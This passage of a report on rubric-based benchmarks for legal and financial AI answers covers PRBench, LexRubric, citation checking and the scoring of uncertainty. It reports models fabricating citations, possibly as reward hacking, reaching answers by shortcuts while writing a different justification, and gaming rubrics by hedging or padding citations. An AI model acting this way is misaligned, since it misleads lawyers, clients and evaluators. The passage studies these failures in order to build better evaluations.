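Another option is to score timeliness separately. *FORCE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents in corporate finance, defines accuracy narrowly as whether factual claims match a set of known facts. It separately assesses whether the data are as recent as the user needs. A developer can then distinguish a model that invents share prices from one that gives last month's.

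### Stating the law, applying it and following procedure

Legal Accuracy covers whether a statement of the law is applicable, correct and complete. Application of Law to the Facts covers what the law requires or permits in the client's situation. Procedural Correctness covers the official process, including deadlines and the required form of documents.

The New Hampshire wiretapping question tests all three on a single issue, the client's mental state. The criteria below, including their statements of the law, come from its rubric.

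| Dimension | What the answer must do | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Legal Accuracy | Recognise that the state supreme court requires a knowing intent to break the wiretapping statute (*State v. Mueller*) | +8 |
| Application of Law to the Facts | Argue that the client lacked this intent, because the aim was to record an illegal search | +8 |
| Procedural Correctness | Argue that the court should dismiss the indictment if it does not allege a knowing mental state | +9 |

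A model might state the rule in *Mueller* correctly but never address what the client was trying to do. Or it might make that argument well but miss that the defence can attack the wording of the indictment. A developer would need different training examples to fix these two failures, so it helps to score them separately. The third criterion includes an "if" because the user never quotes the indictment, so a model would have no basis for declaring it defective.

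Applying the law to the driveway requires an inference, because the user says only that the client was standing there while filming. One criterion gives 7 points for inferring that a driveway is often open to public view, so anyone might see or overhear what happens. This inference is relevant to a legal test in the rubric, which is whether the officer could reasonably believe that nobody would record the conversation.

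Four more criteria cover nearly the same argument about the officer's privacy: on the driveway, in public, while searching the house, and as a reason the client didn't need consent. Each is worth at least 8 points. An answer that relied on free speech and the client's intent would miss at least 32 points for omitting one argument, despite PRBench's rule against overlapping criteria.

The boundary between the dimensions is also not always clear. Recommending dismissal on free-speech grounds earns 10 points for application, while recommending it because of a missing mental state earns points for procedure. They are scored differently because the second argument concerns the form of the charge. But a lawyer would make both arguments in a motion to dismiss, and another expert could reasonably put both criteria under the same dimension.

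The rubric handles one citation well by scoring the case separately from the legal principle. It gives 10 points for citing *Glik v. Cunniffe* and another 10 for stating that people have a constitutional right to record police in public, subject to reasonable limits. A response that states the right without citing the case still earns half the credit.

The rubric's criterion for another citation is badly written. It deducts points under Legal Accuracy if an answer mentions *State v. Gerring*. The expert rated this fault "detrimental", a penalty of 4 to 7 points, but the rubric gives no reason. The criterion also covers any mention of the case, so an answer that explained why *Gerring* doesn't help the client would lose as much as one that built the defence on it. Changing the wording to "Relies on *State v. Gerring* to support the defence" would penalise only the second answer.

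### Defensible answers that the expert did not expect

The New Hampshire rubric gives 8 points for predicting that the charge will probably be dismissed. A more cautious lawyer who made all the same arguments but concluded that the outcome is uncertain would lose those points, even though the question asked for the best strategy, not a prediction.

German examiners may not mark a defensible solution wrong, a rule Nagl traces to decisions of the Federal Constitutional Court in 1991. Exams that control entry to a profession restrict the freedom to choose an occupation, so courts fully review whether an examiner has rejected a defensible solution. Such a solution can still earn fewer points if it is weakly argued.

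A yes-or-no criterion can satisfy this rule if it tests the argument instead of the result. The New Hampshire criterion could become "Assesses the chance of dismissal and supports the assessment with at least one argument about speech, privacy or intent", which both the confident lawyer and the cautious one would pass.

Experts can list alternative acceptable answers when they can foresee them. One LexRubric question concerns two men involved in making and mailing counterfeit cigarettes. A criterion gives 7 points for saying that they may have committed either of two crimes, and naming one is enough. But listing alternatives doesn't always work. The model's answer said that the men's conduct fitted those crimes better than the crime in the question, but according to the published verdict, the judge gave it no points because it hadn't directly said that the men might be guilty of them.

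Another criterion for the same question requires a clear conclusion that neither man committed a third crime, and rejects conditional conclusions. The judge nevertheless passed an answer that described such conduct as "usually" not that crime and left room for further evidence. The expert had tried to exclude answers like this one, yet the same judge was strict about an answer that the expert had tried to accommodate.

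Alternative answers are harder to score when they change which steps are needed. Suppose a rubric gives 4 points for deciding whether a contract exists and 6 for working out the damages for breaking it. A candidate who defensibly argues that there is no contract never reaches the damages. With the usual formula, the candidate can score at most 4 / 10 = 0.40. If the expert removes the damages from the total, the candidate can score 4 / 4 = 1 for much less work. Nagl concludes that alternative paths need their own rule for setting the total points. The other 6 points could go to work that the candidate's path does require, such as showing how to recover money already paid.

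The judge would also need a third verdict besides yes and no, for steps that don't apply. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), a benchmark that checks financial statements against IFRS, uses the labels "complied", "not complied" and "not applicable".

Mistakes that follow from an earlier mistake need similar care. Suppose the Alder question adds a flat 20% tax on reported profit. The correct tax under IFRS is $2.2 million. An answer that capitalises $8 million instead of $6 million reports a profit of $13 million and a tax of $2.6 million. The profit is wrong, but the answer calculates the tax on it correctly. A criterion that requires $2.2 million penalises the same mistake again, which German examination law doesn't allow. The criterion "Calculates tax as 20% of the profit it reports" avoids the double penalty.

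No list will cover every good answer, so Nagl wants LLM judges to flag unexpected solutions for a human examiner. The judges seem to need this help. In BenGER, a benchmark of German legal cases, one of the main disagreements between the judge and human graders was over results reached by a different route from the reference solution. In a Thai bar-exam study, three examiners disagreed about how to read the marking rules. Of 26 LLM judges, 22 scored in line with the majority reading or close to it, and none reproduced the minority reading, which was also defensible. Nagl found no automatic grader of legal answers that researchers had tested on alternative solutions or follow-on mistakes.

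The judge in *JFinBench* lists the conclusions, rules and applications to the facts in a model answer, then counts how many the exam answer covers. Like PRBench, this method separates knowing a rule from applying it, but it gives no credit for a sound alternative argument that isn't in the model answer.

Leniency has risks too. In a Polish study that Nagl describes, an AI judge that had the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis gave three AI-written court judgments between 85 and 90 points out of 100. The human committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors.

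Exam rules may also be too generous for professional advice. A student can earn a good mark by defending a minority view, but a client needs to know what a court is likely to do. In the tax example, the client needs the correct tax bill, not just a consistent one. For advice, a sensible compromise is to accept a minority view only if it is labelled as one, and to have one criterion require the correct final figure.

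### What current models score

In the original PRBench tests of 2025, GPT-5 scored highest on both Legal Accuracy and Financial Accuracy, followed by Grok 4 Fast Reasoning. GPT-5 also beat Grok 4 Fast Reasoning by more than 10% on Procedural Correctness. The best overall scores in those tests were 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law.

Scores have risen since. On the Scale Labs law leaderboard, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scores 61.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 58.8%. Muse Spark 1.3 also leads in finance with 59.5%, according to the Scale Labs overview of its benchmarks. But GPT-6.2 Astra scores 43.1% in law, below the 49.0% of GPT-5, which is more than a year older. These scores combine all the rubric dimensions, so GPT-6.2 Astra might know as much law as GPT-5 but explain less or give less practical advice.

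*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tests accounting more directly, by giving nine models 160 tasks such as reconciling accounts and posting transactions. Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4% of the criteria. Each model tried every task eight times, and none got more than 2.6% of the tasks completely right on all eight attempts.

The gap between those two figures matters because an accountant can't submit books that are 56% correct. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* reports that 58% of the tasks were not fully solved by any model. It classes 79.2% of Claude Fable 5's failures as reasoning mistakes rather than failures to find information. For example, a model might spot a discrepancy early and then contradict that finding in the final entry. PRBench's ban on contradictions covers this mistake, but a judge can catch it only if an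 expert has written a criterion for that particular figure.

The meaning of a high score also depends on who decided the right answers. In *IFRS Compliance Verification*, three language models labelled the data, and humans checked only the items on which the models disagreed, leaving 11,161 unchecked. A system that scores well on those unchecked items agrees with the three models, which may all have misread the same rule.

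### Knowing Chinese law or citing it

LexRubric reports a separate Legal Accuracy score for each of 18 models. The table compares some of these scores with the models' scores on Reasoning & Logic, the dimension for clear legal reasoning supported by facts and rules.

| Model | Legal Accuracy (%) | Reasoning & Logic (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 69.51 | 77.14 | 7.63 |
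| Kimi K2.6 | 68.53 | 79.08 | 10.55 |
| LegalOne-8B | 61.65 | 67.31 | 5.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.60 | 72.24 | 11.64 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 59.46 | 72.17 | 12.71 |
| GPT-5.2 | 37.75 | 63.87 | 26.12 |

Most models do somewhat worse on accuracy than on reasoning, but GPT-5.2's gap is about twice as large as any other model's. LegalOne-8B, a small legal model from a team that includes Chen and Li, has a much smaller gap and slightly beats Claude Sonnet 4.6 on accuracy despite weaker reasoning. This suggests the accuracy dimension rewards specific knowledge of Chinese law, as it should.

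Chen and colleagues warn that models strong in other legal systems may be at a disadvantage if developers haven't adapted them to Chinese law. That can't fully explain GPT-5.2's score, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 also comes from an American company and scores 23 points higher.

The wording of the criteria may explain part of the gap. Some criteria, as in the case of the car with three creditors, require both an article number and the rule itself, so an answer that explains the rule but omits the number gets no credit. For example, one Legal Accuracy criterion worth 9 points requires both Article 215 of the Criminal Law and an explanation of what the article protects. PRBench, by contrast, gave separate credit for *Glik* and for the right to record police.

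GPT-5.2's other scores fit this explanation. It ranks eighth of the 18 models on Completeness, which covers key facts, legal elements and exceptions, but fourteenth on Legal Accuracy. It seems to raise many of the right points without earning the accuracy credit for them. But Legal Accuracy also includes penalties for errors, so the lower rank may also reflect false statements about Chinese law.

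Splitting the combined criteria would help settle the question. An expert could turn "cites Article 215 and explains what it protects" into two criteria and have the judge grade GPT-5.2's existing answers again. If the model did well on the explanations and badly on the citations, it would mainly need access to the statutes, but if it did badly on both, it would need to learn more Chinese law.

Access to sources might not be enough. On the hardest PRBench law questions, web search raised o3's score from 0.352 to 0.398 but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.297 to 0.255. Akyürek and colleagues attribute such drops mainly to models relying on search results instead of giving a coherent answer.

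Separate criteria for the rule and its citation would also let experts weight citations to suit the reader. A lawyer needs the article number to check the rule and quote it in court. A tenant who wants to know whether a landlord can keep a deposit mostly needs the rule to be right.

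## Showing the reasoning so that another professional can check it

If a model gives only a share price, the accountant who has to approve it cannot check it without redoing the work, even if the price is right. In finance, PRBench scores checkability under Process Transparency & Auditability, which rewards formulas, reasoning steps, references and supporting data.

In the PRBench question about a bank's liquid assets, two criteria carry this label. One gives 9 points for explaining that the bank should set its warning levels by working back from the point of failure. The other gives 7 points for stating whether each emergency step adds liquid assets or reduces cash outflows over the next 30 days. A treasurer with that information could rework the plan for a different bank. Oddly, the formula for the liquidity ratio counts under Financial Accuracy, although formulas are the first item in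 the definition of transparency.

### How much working is enough

Auditors face the same question about their working papers. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US public companies. Its *AS 1215* requires the papers to let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job understand what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. The latest amendments to the standard take effect on 15 December 2026. The international standard contains nearly the same test, as its Irish version shows (IAASA's *ISA 230*, 2023).

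The reader in this test is an expert, so a valuation doesn't have to explain what a discount rate is, but it must include everything the expert needs to follow the work. Under the PCAOB standard, a spoken explanation given later is not enough on its own. An LLM judge has to be at least as strict, because it has only the written answer.

Some of the auditors' more detailed rules also translate well into criteria. The examples on the right are invented.

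| Rule for auditors | Matching criterion for a company valuation |
|---|---|
| Identify the items inspected, for example by invoice number | Names each company used for comparison and the date of its share price |
| Document more where the work required more judgement | Gives a reason for choosing a 10% discount rate |
| Keep evidence that contradicts the conclusion | Mentions that a buyer recently offered less for the company |

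Few rubric writers would think to check whether the work discloses evidence against its conclusion. A valuation can show every step of its arithmetic and still mislead if it leaves out an offer that implies a different value.

### Why PRBench has this dimension only in finance

In law, PRBench divides the same work between two other dimensions. Citations such as *Glik v. Cunniffe* count under Legal Accuracy, and the argument built on them counts under Application of Law to the Facts.

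Finance and law rubrics have good reason to treat reasoning differently, because a buyer can use a share price without seeing the calculation, while a defence lawyer needs the argument itself for the motion to dismiss. A separate legal criterion for "shows the reasoning" would mostly repeat the criteria for application, so an answer without an argument would lose points twice. PLawBench has a separate Legal Reasoning dimension, but defines it as the inference that connects facts to rules, which is close to what PRBench calls application.

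The case for scoring citations as part of Legal Accuracy is weaker, because a combined score can't distinguish a model that gets the law wrong from one that leaves out the source. GPT-5.2's score on Chinese law is an example. Law rubrics probably don't need a transparency dimension, but they would benefit from a separate score for sources.

### Right or wrong, checkable or opaque

Transparency and accuracy can vary independently. Suppose a user wants to value Birch Foods, an invented company that will generate $5 million in cash for its investors next year. The user assumes a 10% discount rate and 2% annual growth forever. The standard formula divides next year's cash by the difference between the two rates, which gives $5 million / 0.08 = $62.5 million.

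| | Checkable | Opaque |
|---|---|---|
| **Right** | "$62.5 million, which is $5 million ÷ (10% − 2%)" | "About $62.5 million, using standard valuation methods" |
| **Wrong** | "$41.7 million, which is $5 million ÷ (10% + 2%)" | "About $41.7 million, using standard valuation methods" |

An analyst would spot the plus sign in the wrong but checkable answer and correct it in seconds. The two opaque answers look equally trustworthy, and the analyst would have to redo the valuation to find out which is right.

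If a rubric gives 10 points for the correct value and 5 for the working, the top row scores 15 and 10, and the bottom row scores 5 and 0. These scores depend on how the criterion for the working is worded. Under PRBench's definition, an answer should demonstrate "correct work", and a criterion that copied this phrase would give both wrong answers no points. The wording "Shows the formula and the inputs behind its value" would give credit for the working even when the value is wrong.

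A wrong valuation still deserves some points if the reader is an expert, because the mistake is visible and easy to fix. But a shop owner selling a business might never notice the plus sign, and might trust the figure more because it came with a formula.

Akyürek and colleagues report that models frequently reach correct conclusions through incomplete or opaque reasoning. Scale AI, which built PRBench, calls such answers unusable in a professional setting. "Unusable" is a little strong, since an analyst who has already valued Birch could still use the opaque $62.5 million figure as a second opinion.

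Neither account includes a figure for how often this happens. The PRBench team could use the verdicts it already has to count the finance answers that meet the main accuracy criteria but miss the transparency ones. Until someone does that, "frequently" could mean a tenth of the correct answers or half of them. The finding is also based on models from 2025.

### When one slip spoils every later step

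The tax on Alder Pumps' misstated profit was a simple example of what Nagl calls a follow-on error, a step that is wrong only because an earlier one was wrong. An early error does much more damage in a longer calculation.

Suppose the user now wants Birch's share price. The company expects sales of $50 million, 10% of which becomes cash for investors. It has $22.5 million of debt and 10 million shares. The correct price is $4.00. A model misreads 10% as 12% and makes no other mistake.

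| Step | Correct figure | Model's figure | Criterion that allows for the earlier slip | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash for investors | $5 million | $6 million | Gives $5 million | No |
| Value of the company | $62.5 million | $75 million | Divides its own cash figure by 8% | Yes |
| Value after debt | $40 million | $52.5 million | Subtracts $22.5 million from its own company value | Yes |
| Price per share | $4.00 | $5.25 | Divides its own value after debt by 10 million | Yes |

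If each step is worth 5 points and the criteria require the correct figures, a single error reduces the answer's score to 0 out of 20. With the criteria in the table, the answer scores 15 out of 20, or 0.75. The table's criteria also fit PRBench's rule against overlapping criteria better.

But 0.75 is too high a score for this answer. The debt stays the same, so overstating the cash by 20% overstates the share price by 31%, and someone who bought the whole company at that price would pay $12.5 million too much. An expert could replace the first criterion with "Gives $4.00 per share", worth 10 points. The answer would then score 15 / 25 = 0.60 and would still lose points only once for the mistake. However, an answer with a mistake in one of the last three steps would lose points for both the step and the result.

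Nagl's rules for exams help with harder cases. Each new mistake counts separately, so if the model had also added Birch's debt instead of subtracting it, it would lose the points for that step too. When an answer contradicts itself, the grader must not automatically choose the version that scores best. A valuation that gives $6 million in the text and $5 million in a table shouldn't get credit for both.

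These criteria work only when the model shows its steps. A bare "$5.25" would score nothing, because the judge couldn't tell whether it came from one error or four. The criteria also require the judge to find a figure in the answer and calculate with it. As with adding up points, it would be safer to have the judge extract the figures and ordinary code do the arithmetic.

### A reference is not proof

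References are meant to make an answer checkable, but they can also make a false statement look well supported. The source in a legal citation must exist, support the claim, and still be in force. Lawyers regularly file documents that cite sources that don't exist. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations (material that a model made up), 1,264 of them from 2026.

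Tools built for lawyers hallucinate less than general chatbots, but still too often. In an earlier test, commercial tools that search legal databases hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. In a different study, general-purpose models hallucinated on at least 58%. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that the test of commercial tools covered a few products on one set of questions at one point in time, so it may not describe the tools lawyers use now. Newer models haven't reliably solved the problem. According to *Commit or Abstain?*, GPT-5.1 produced false citations more often than the best GPT-4o version of mid-2024.

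Rubrics can make the problem of fabricated citations worse. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested twelve versions of open-weight models on 900 questions in law, science and medicine. Some had only learned to predict text, while others had gone through post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people like. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models but not in the others, and the difference between the two effects was 47.8 percentage points.

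Naboulsi also built an automatic scorer that used only surface features of the citations, such as their number. It scored the post-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time. Naboulsi doesn't conclude that training rewards caused the fabrication, because the models may have been following instructions. The largest model had 72 billion parameters, so frontier models may behave differently. Even so, a rubric criterion such as "Cites at least three cases" gives a model points for adding an invented case to reach three.

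#### How benchmarks score sources

The legal AI company Harvey addressed this early by scoring sources separately (*Introducing BigLaw Bench*, 2024). If a rubric requires an answer to say that a termination fee is $10 million, the answer earns a separate point for identifying the document that proves it. The source score is the share of correct statements that the model supports in this way. The main score also deducts points for hallucinations (Yang, Chen and colleagues, *JudgmentBench*, 2026).

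The first results showed why it is useful to score answers and sources separately. *Harvey Launches Legal GenAI Evaluation System* (Artificial Lawyer, 2024) reports that GPT-4o scored 61% for its answers and only 24% for its sources, while Harvey's own system scored 74% and 68%. Claude 3.5 scored 8% for sources. Harvey was comparing its own product with competitors' models, and the low source scores are partly because it didn't ask the models for sources, which they didn't usually provide unprompted. When Harvey did ask, the models made up quotations and page numbers, and their answers got worse.

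The test was also lenient. Harvey's *BigLaw Bench* (2024) post on sources explains that a link to the right document was enough, even if it didn't point to the relevant passage. With only that link, a lawyer could still take a long time to find one clause in a 200-page merger agreement.

In *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), Li, Xie and colleagues use a stricter method for long reports on Chinese law. They score each citation on whether the source exists, whether the report describes it faithfully and whether it supports the claim. They multiply the three scores, so a citation to an invented case gets zero however relevant it sounds, and then average the results over all the citations.

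A report with no citations gets a perfect 1 under this formula, so a model can appear reliable by citing little. Farui, a Chinese legal product, had the highest trust score at 0.91 but scored only 0.03 for the amount of legal evidence it supplied. Better search tools don't necessarily improve the trust score. When the team added case-law search to a Qwen model that could already search statutes, its evidence score rose from 0.34 to 0.49, but its trust score fell from 0.80 to 0.74. The model cited far more cases and got more of them wrong.

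A third approach is to fail the whole answer. In *Legal Research Bench*, Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 413 questions on US law, along with tools for searching the web and court decisions. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion and all its links lead to the authorities it claims to cite. In 4.3% of runs, the answer met every criterion but failed because of its links. The best model in the paper earned 85.4% of the available points but passed only 42.9% of the questions. By 5 November 2026, the top score on the leaderboard for Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) had reached 55.77%.

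This benchmark also has 66 questions whose answers depend on whether a law is still in force. Each question whose answer could change over time has a date. The agents passed 28.7% of the 66, about the same as their average for the whole benchmark, so outdated law doesn't seem to be a particular weakness when a model can search. Questions with conflicting authorities were harder, and the agents passed 20.4% of them.

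#### Why the judge can't check citations alone

Giving the LLM judge the added criterion "All citations support the claims made" is risky, as *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) shows. Verma took real citations from court opinions and lawyers' briefs and altered some of them. Fourteen model configurations then read each passage with the text of the cited source and decided whether the source supported the claim.

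The models caught 93% to 100% of the citations that Verma had replaced with an unrelated case. When Verma changed only the page number, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. They tended to accept a page because it discussed the right topic. Some of the altered pages may have supported the claim, since legal analysts agreed with the expected labels only 84% to 88% of the time, but the gap between the two tests is still large.

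An agent that can look things up is better able to catch fabrications, but it also raises false alarms. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5 found 84.4% of them, but its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that are right, was 55.0%. If both figures come from the same counts, only about 41% of its warnings were right.

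So a rubric needs more than one kind of check. Code can look up every citation in a legal database. For the authorities an expert expects, the criterion can include the relevant point and page, so that the judge doesn't have to know them. A person can review a sample of the authorities the expert didn't expect. The New Hampshire wiretapping rubric has no criterion that deducts points for invented authorities, so a model could cite *Glik* correctly, add an invented case and lose no points.

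### The written reasoning may not be the real reasoning

A model can also reach an answer by one method and justify it with another. In the Birch example, it might multiply the company's yearly cash by 12.5, a common multiple in sales of food companies, to get $62.5 million, and then write out the discount formula. This does little harm if the user supplied the rates. But if the model chose them, it may have picked 10% and 2% because they produce the figure it already had, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal this.

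There is some evidence of similar behaviour in science and mathematics. Naboulsi describes a 2026 study in which Ren and colleagues looked for correct answers that models had reached by invalid shortcuts, such as trying candidate answers or starting from an answer and checking that it fits. The rate of such shortcuts rose from 2.2% on the easiest problems to 37.4% on the hardest. The true rates are probably higher, because the automatic detector missed 39% of the shortcuts experts had confirmed. The audit also relied on the models' written solutions, so it would have missed any shortcut that left no trace in them.

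An audit file has to support the auditor's conclusion, but it doesn't have to record all the thinking that led there. FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 230* (2013), an older British version of the international standard, doesn't require auditors to keep superseded drafts or notes of preliminary thinking. Similarly, an analyst can check a formula, its inputs and a citation without knowing how the model found them. A checkable account is therefore worth scoring even if the model partly reconstructed it afterwards.

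The score shows only that a reader can check this valuation, not that the model will use the same method next time. A developer can test whether it does by changing an input and asking again. If Birch's growth rate rises from 2% to 3%, the formula gives $71.4 million, and a model that still answers $62.5 million wasn't using the formula.

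## Handling uncertainty and ambiguous facts

The Birch Foods valuation was easy to check because the user supplied both the discount rate and the growth rate. Clients often leave such facts out, and PRBench's Handling Uncertainty category scores how an answer deals with the omission. Akyürek and colleagues give credit for stating assumptions, asking clarifying questions and setting out alternative scenarios. In law, an answer that sets out scenarios must also explain how the law applies to each set of facts.

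Suppose Birch's owner had not given a growth rate. A model could do any of the following:

- Ask what growth the owner expects. This gets the right input but costs the owner another message.
- Assume 2% and say so. The owner gets $62.5 million at once, but the figure is wrong if the business is shrinking.
- Give scenarios. With growth of 1%, 2% or 3%, the company is worth $55.6 million, $62.5 million or $71.4 million.

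Scenarios work well for one missing fact, but their number grows quickly as more facts are missing. Three missing facts with two possible answers each produce eight scenarios, and few people would read them all. PRBench's definition joins the three moves with "or", so an answer doesn't have to make all of them. The expert has to decide which one each question requires.

### Could another fact change the answer?

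In LexRubric's consensus standard on uncertainty, Chen and colleagues distinguish reducible uncertainty, which a further fact from the user would remove, from irreducible uncertainty, which would remain because the law or the future is unsettled. The model should ask targeted questions when the uncertainty is reducible, say that the law is uncertain when it is irreducible, and give a definite answer when there is no substantial uncertainty.

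When a fact is missing, an expert has to ask whether it could change the conclusion. *When to Stop Asking* (2026), a study of medical questions, distinguishes this from how many of the relevant facts the user has supplied, since one missing fact can matter more than ten others. The study criticises an earlier medical benchmark that created incomplete cases by gradually removing facts from complete ones, because a model could do well by noticing that a case had few facts, without working out whether the answer could still change.

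Rubric writers most easily neglect questions with no real uncertainty. PRBench's definition of handling uncertainty covers only incomplete or ambiguous information, so it doesn't prompt experts to penalise doubt about a clear question. Under the usual scoring formula, a needless caveat doesn't lower the score unless someone writes a negative criterion for it. If many rubrics reward caveats and few penalise them, a model can raise its score by hedging everything.

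Some caveats are useful and shouldn't be treated as hedges, though. LexRubric's rubric for the car with three creditors rewards an answer for advising the user to check the order of payment against the registration documents. This is sensible because a real creditor may be wrong about what the other lender registered. An answer that refused to rank the creditors until someone had checked would be much less useful, because the user gave enough facts for a ranking.

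### A dismissed employee in three versions

Small changes to a question can change which response is right. In these invented examples, the user has lost a job after three years.

| What the user writes | Uncertainty | What a good answer does |
|---|---|---|
| "My employer dismissed me and won't say why. Is that legal?" | Reducible | Asks where the user works and outlines how the answer depends on it |
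| "I worked in England. My employer dismissed me for one rude post about a customer. Here are the post, the company's policy and the notes of my hearing. Will I win a claim?" | Irreducible | Says that the result is uncertain, which way it leans and why |
| "I was an employee in England. My employer dismissed me and won't say why. Can I demand written reasons?" | None | Says yes |

In most US states, an employer can dismiss someone without giving a reason, as long as the real reason isn't illegal, such as discrimination. In England, an employee with three years' service can claim unfair dismissal, and the employer has to show a fair reason. The answer to the first question therefore depends on the user's location.

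It doesn't decide the second question. An English employment tribunal would ask whether a reasonable employer could have dismissed someone for that post, and two tribunals could disagree. Asking the user more questions would only delay the answer. For the third question, the user hasn't given a salary or job title, but neither affects the right to written reasons.

An expert might write these criteria:

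| Question | Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Is it legal? | Asks which country or state the user works in | +6 |
| | States that employers in most US states can dismiss an employee without giving a reason | +4 |
| | States that an employee in England with three years' service can claim unfair dismissal | +4 |
| | Applies the law of one place without saying that this is an assumption | -8 |
| Will I win? | States that tribunals could disagree about whether the dismissal was reasonable | +6 |
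| | Says whether the claim is more likely to succeed or fail | +5 |
| | Supports its prediction with a fact from the user's documents | +5 |
| | Says that the user is certain to win or certain to lose | -7 |
| Can I demand reasons? | States that the user is entitled to written reasons on request | +8 |
| | Says that the entitlement depends on facts the user has not given | -6 |

For the third question, a plain "yes" scores 8 / 8 = 1, while "Yes, but it may depend on details you haven't mentioned" scores 2 / 8 = 0.25. Without the negative criterion, both answers would get full marks.

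For the first question, an answer that asks for the location and covers both places scores 14 / 14 = 1. An answer that says it is assuming England scores 4 / 14 = 0.29, while one that assumes England without saying so scores -4 / 14 = -0.29. A reply that only asks "Where do you work?" scores 6 / 14 = 0.43. That may be too low, since the user could reply with one word and then get an answer without any irrelevant law.

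Questions as vague as the first are probably rarer in benchmarks than in real life. Akyürek and colleagues encouraged their experts to hint at the jurisdiction, partly to make the rubrics less subjective. Chen and colleagues started with more than 50,000 real queries, filtered them partly by completeness, and rewrote some that were unclear. Both choices make fair criteria easier to write but remove some of the ambiguity this dimension is meant to test.

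### How accountants and lawyers turn doubt into an answer

Professional rules often specify exactly how an adviser must handle uncertainty about the future. Suppose a company has a 55% chance of losing a lawsuit. If it loses, it will pay between $2 million and $10 million, and no figure in that range is more likely than another. The accountant must still decide how to report the lawsuit in the company's accounts.

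Under IAS 37, the IFRS standard on provisions, a company records a liability if it will more likely than not have to pay and can estimate the amount reliably. With a 55% chance of having to pay, the company passes this test. IAS 37 uses the midpoint of a range when every amount in it is equally likely, so the company records $6 million, before any discount for paying later.

Under ASC 450, the US rules on uncertain losses, "probable" means the loss is likely to occur. The rules give no percentage, but accountants commonly read this as about 70% or more. At 55%, the company would normally record nothing and disclose the possible loss in the notes. If the chance of losing rose to 85%, the company would record the lowest figure in the range, $2 million.

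| Chance of losing | IFRS | US GAAP |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | Record $6 million | Record nothing, but disclose a possible loss of $2 million to $10 million |
| 85% | Record $6 million | Record $2 million and disclose that the loss could be up to $8 million higher |

A model could easily multiply the 55% chance by the $6 million midpoint and record the expected loss of $3.3 million as the liability for this lawsuit. That figure is plausible but wrong under both sets of rules, though it might help the company decide whether to settle. An expert could add the negative criterion "Records $3.3 million as the liability".

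The example also shows that an expert should classify the user's question, not the situation behind it. Nobody knows how the lawsuit will end, but if the user specifies IFRS and gives these estimates, the correct entry is $6 million, and a model is wrong to hedge about it. If the user doesn't name the accounting framework, that uncertainty is reducible, and the model can ask which one applies or give both treatments.

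Professions can define the same word differently. Under a policy the American Bar Association adopted in 1975, a lawyer writing to a company's auditors calls a loss "probable" only if the company's chance of winning is slight. An accountant applying IFRS would call a loss with a 55% chance "probable", but a lawyer following that policy would not. A criterion that requires an answer to call the loss "probable" therefore has to specify which definition applies.

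US tax advisers use a whole scale of phrases to tell clients how likely a tax position is to survive a challenge:

| Wording of the opinion | Approximate chance that the position stands |
|---|---|
| "Will" | 90% or more |
| "Should" | 70% to 75% |
| "More likely than not" | More than 50% |
| "Substantial authority" | 40% |
| "Reasonable basis" | 20% |

Treasury regulations define "more likely than not" as a chance above 50%. The percentages attached to other confidence levels are conventions, and advisers differ on them. These levels affect penalties. A taxpayer who loses a dispute can usually avoid the penalty for substantially understating tax if there was substantial authority for the position. Lawyers make a similar distinction in some commercial opinions, where writing that a court "should" rule a certain way expresses more doubt than writing that it "would".

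Rubric writers can borrow the scales that professionals use to express confidence, such as the standards in tax opinions. In one LexRubric question, a former friend is suing the user over an alleged loan. A criterion gives 6 points for concluding that the former friend's chance of winning is relatively low and that full repayment is highly unlikely, though a court might order partial repayment. This rewards a prediction with the right amount of doubt, but two graders might disagree about whether a response that calls the claim "an uphill struggle" has rated the chance as "relatively low". A criterion for a tax question could use more standard wording, such as "Concludes that the position meets the 'more likely than not' standard but not the 'should' standard". If careful advisers could differ by one level, the expert writing the criterion can accept the neighbouring level too.

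### When a criterion counts assumptions

PRBench's rubric on a bank's liquid assets has one criterion under Handling Uncertainty. It gives 7 points to an answer that states at least five of seven assumptions:

- the size of the bank's secured credit lines
- the number of counterparties
- the mix of liquid assets
- where the bank holds its assets
- which currencies it needs
- which assets are eligible
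- the limit on assets already pledged

A treasurer needs these facts, and a judge can count them without deciding whether the answer shows good judgement. But the criterion treats all seven as equally important. An answer could leave out the size of the credit lines, list the last five items and get full marks. Another could explain that the plan fails if lenders cut those lines by half, and get no marks because it names only one assumption.

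Both answers might name an assumption without using it. The rubric gives 4 points for a backup option in case the secured lines shrink, but it counts them under Practical Utility. A model can therefore earn more for listing assumptions than for planning around the one most likely to cause trouble.

The criterion is also narrower than PRBench's definition. A model that asked the treasurer for the currencies and the size of the credit lines would make one of the three moves, but it would get no points on this criterion unless it also stated enough assumptions.

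An expert could replace the count with two criteria:

- "States that the plan assumes lenders will honour the bank's secured credit lines" (+3)
- "Explains what the bank should do differently if it can draw only half of those lines" (+4)

These criteria reward an answer for identifying the assumption that matters most and considering its consequences. But the expert has to decide in advance which assumption that is, and another treasurer might choose the one about currencies. The expert could then accept either assumption, as long as the answer explains how the plan would change if it were false.

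### Do models notice that facts are missing?

In the original PRBench tests, GPT-5 scored highest on Handling Uncertainty in both finance and law, but Scale AI described the dimension as a clear weak point for all five models in its launch comparison. The current leaderboard gives only overall scores, so it doesn't show whether newer models do better on this dimension.

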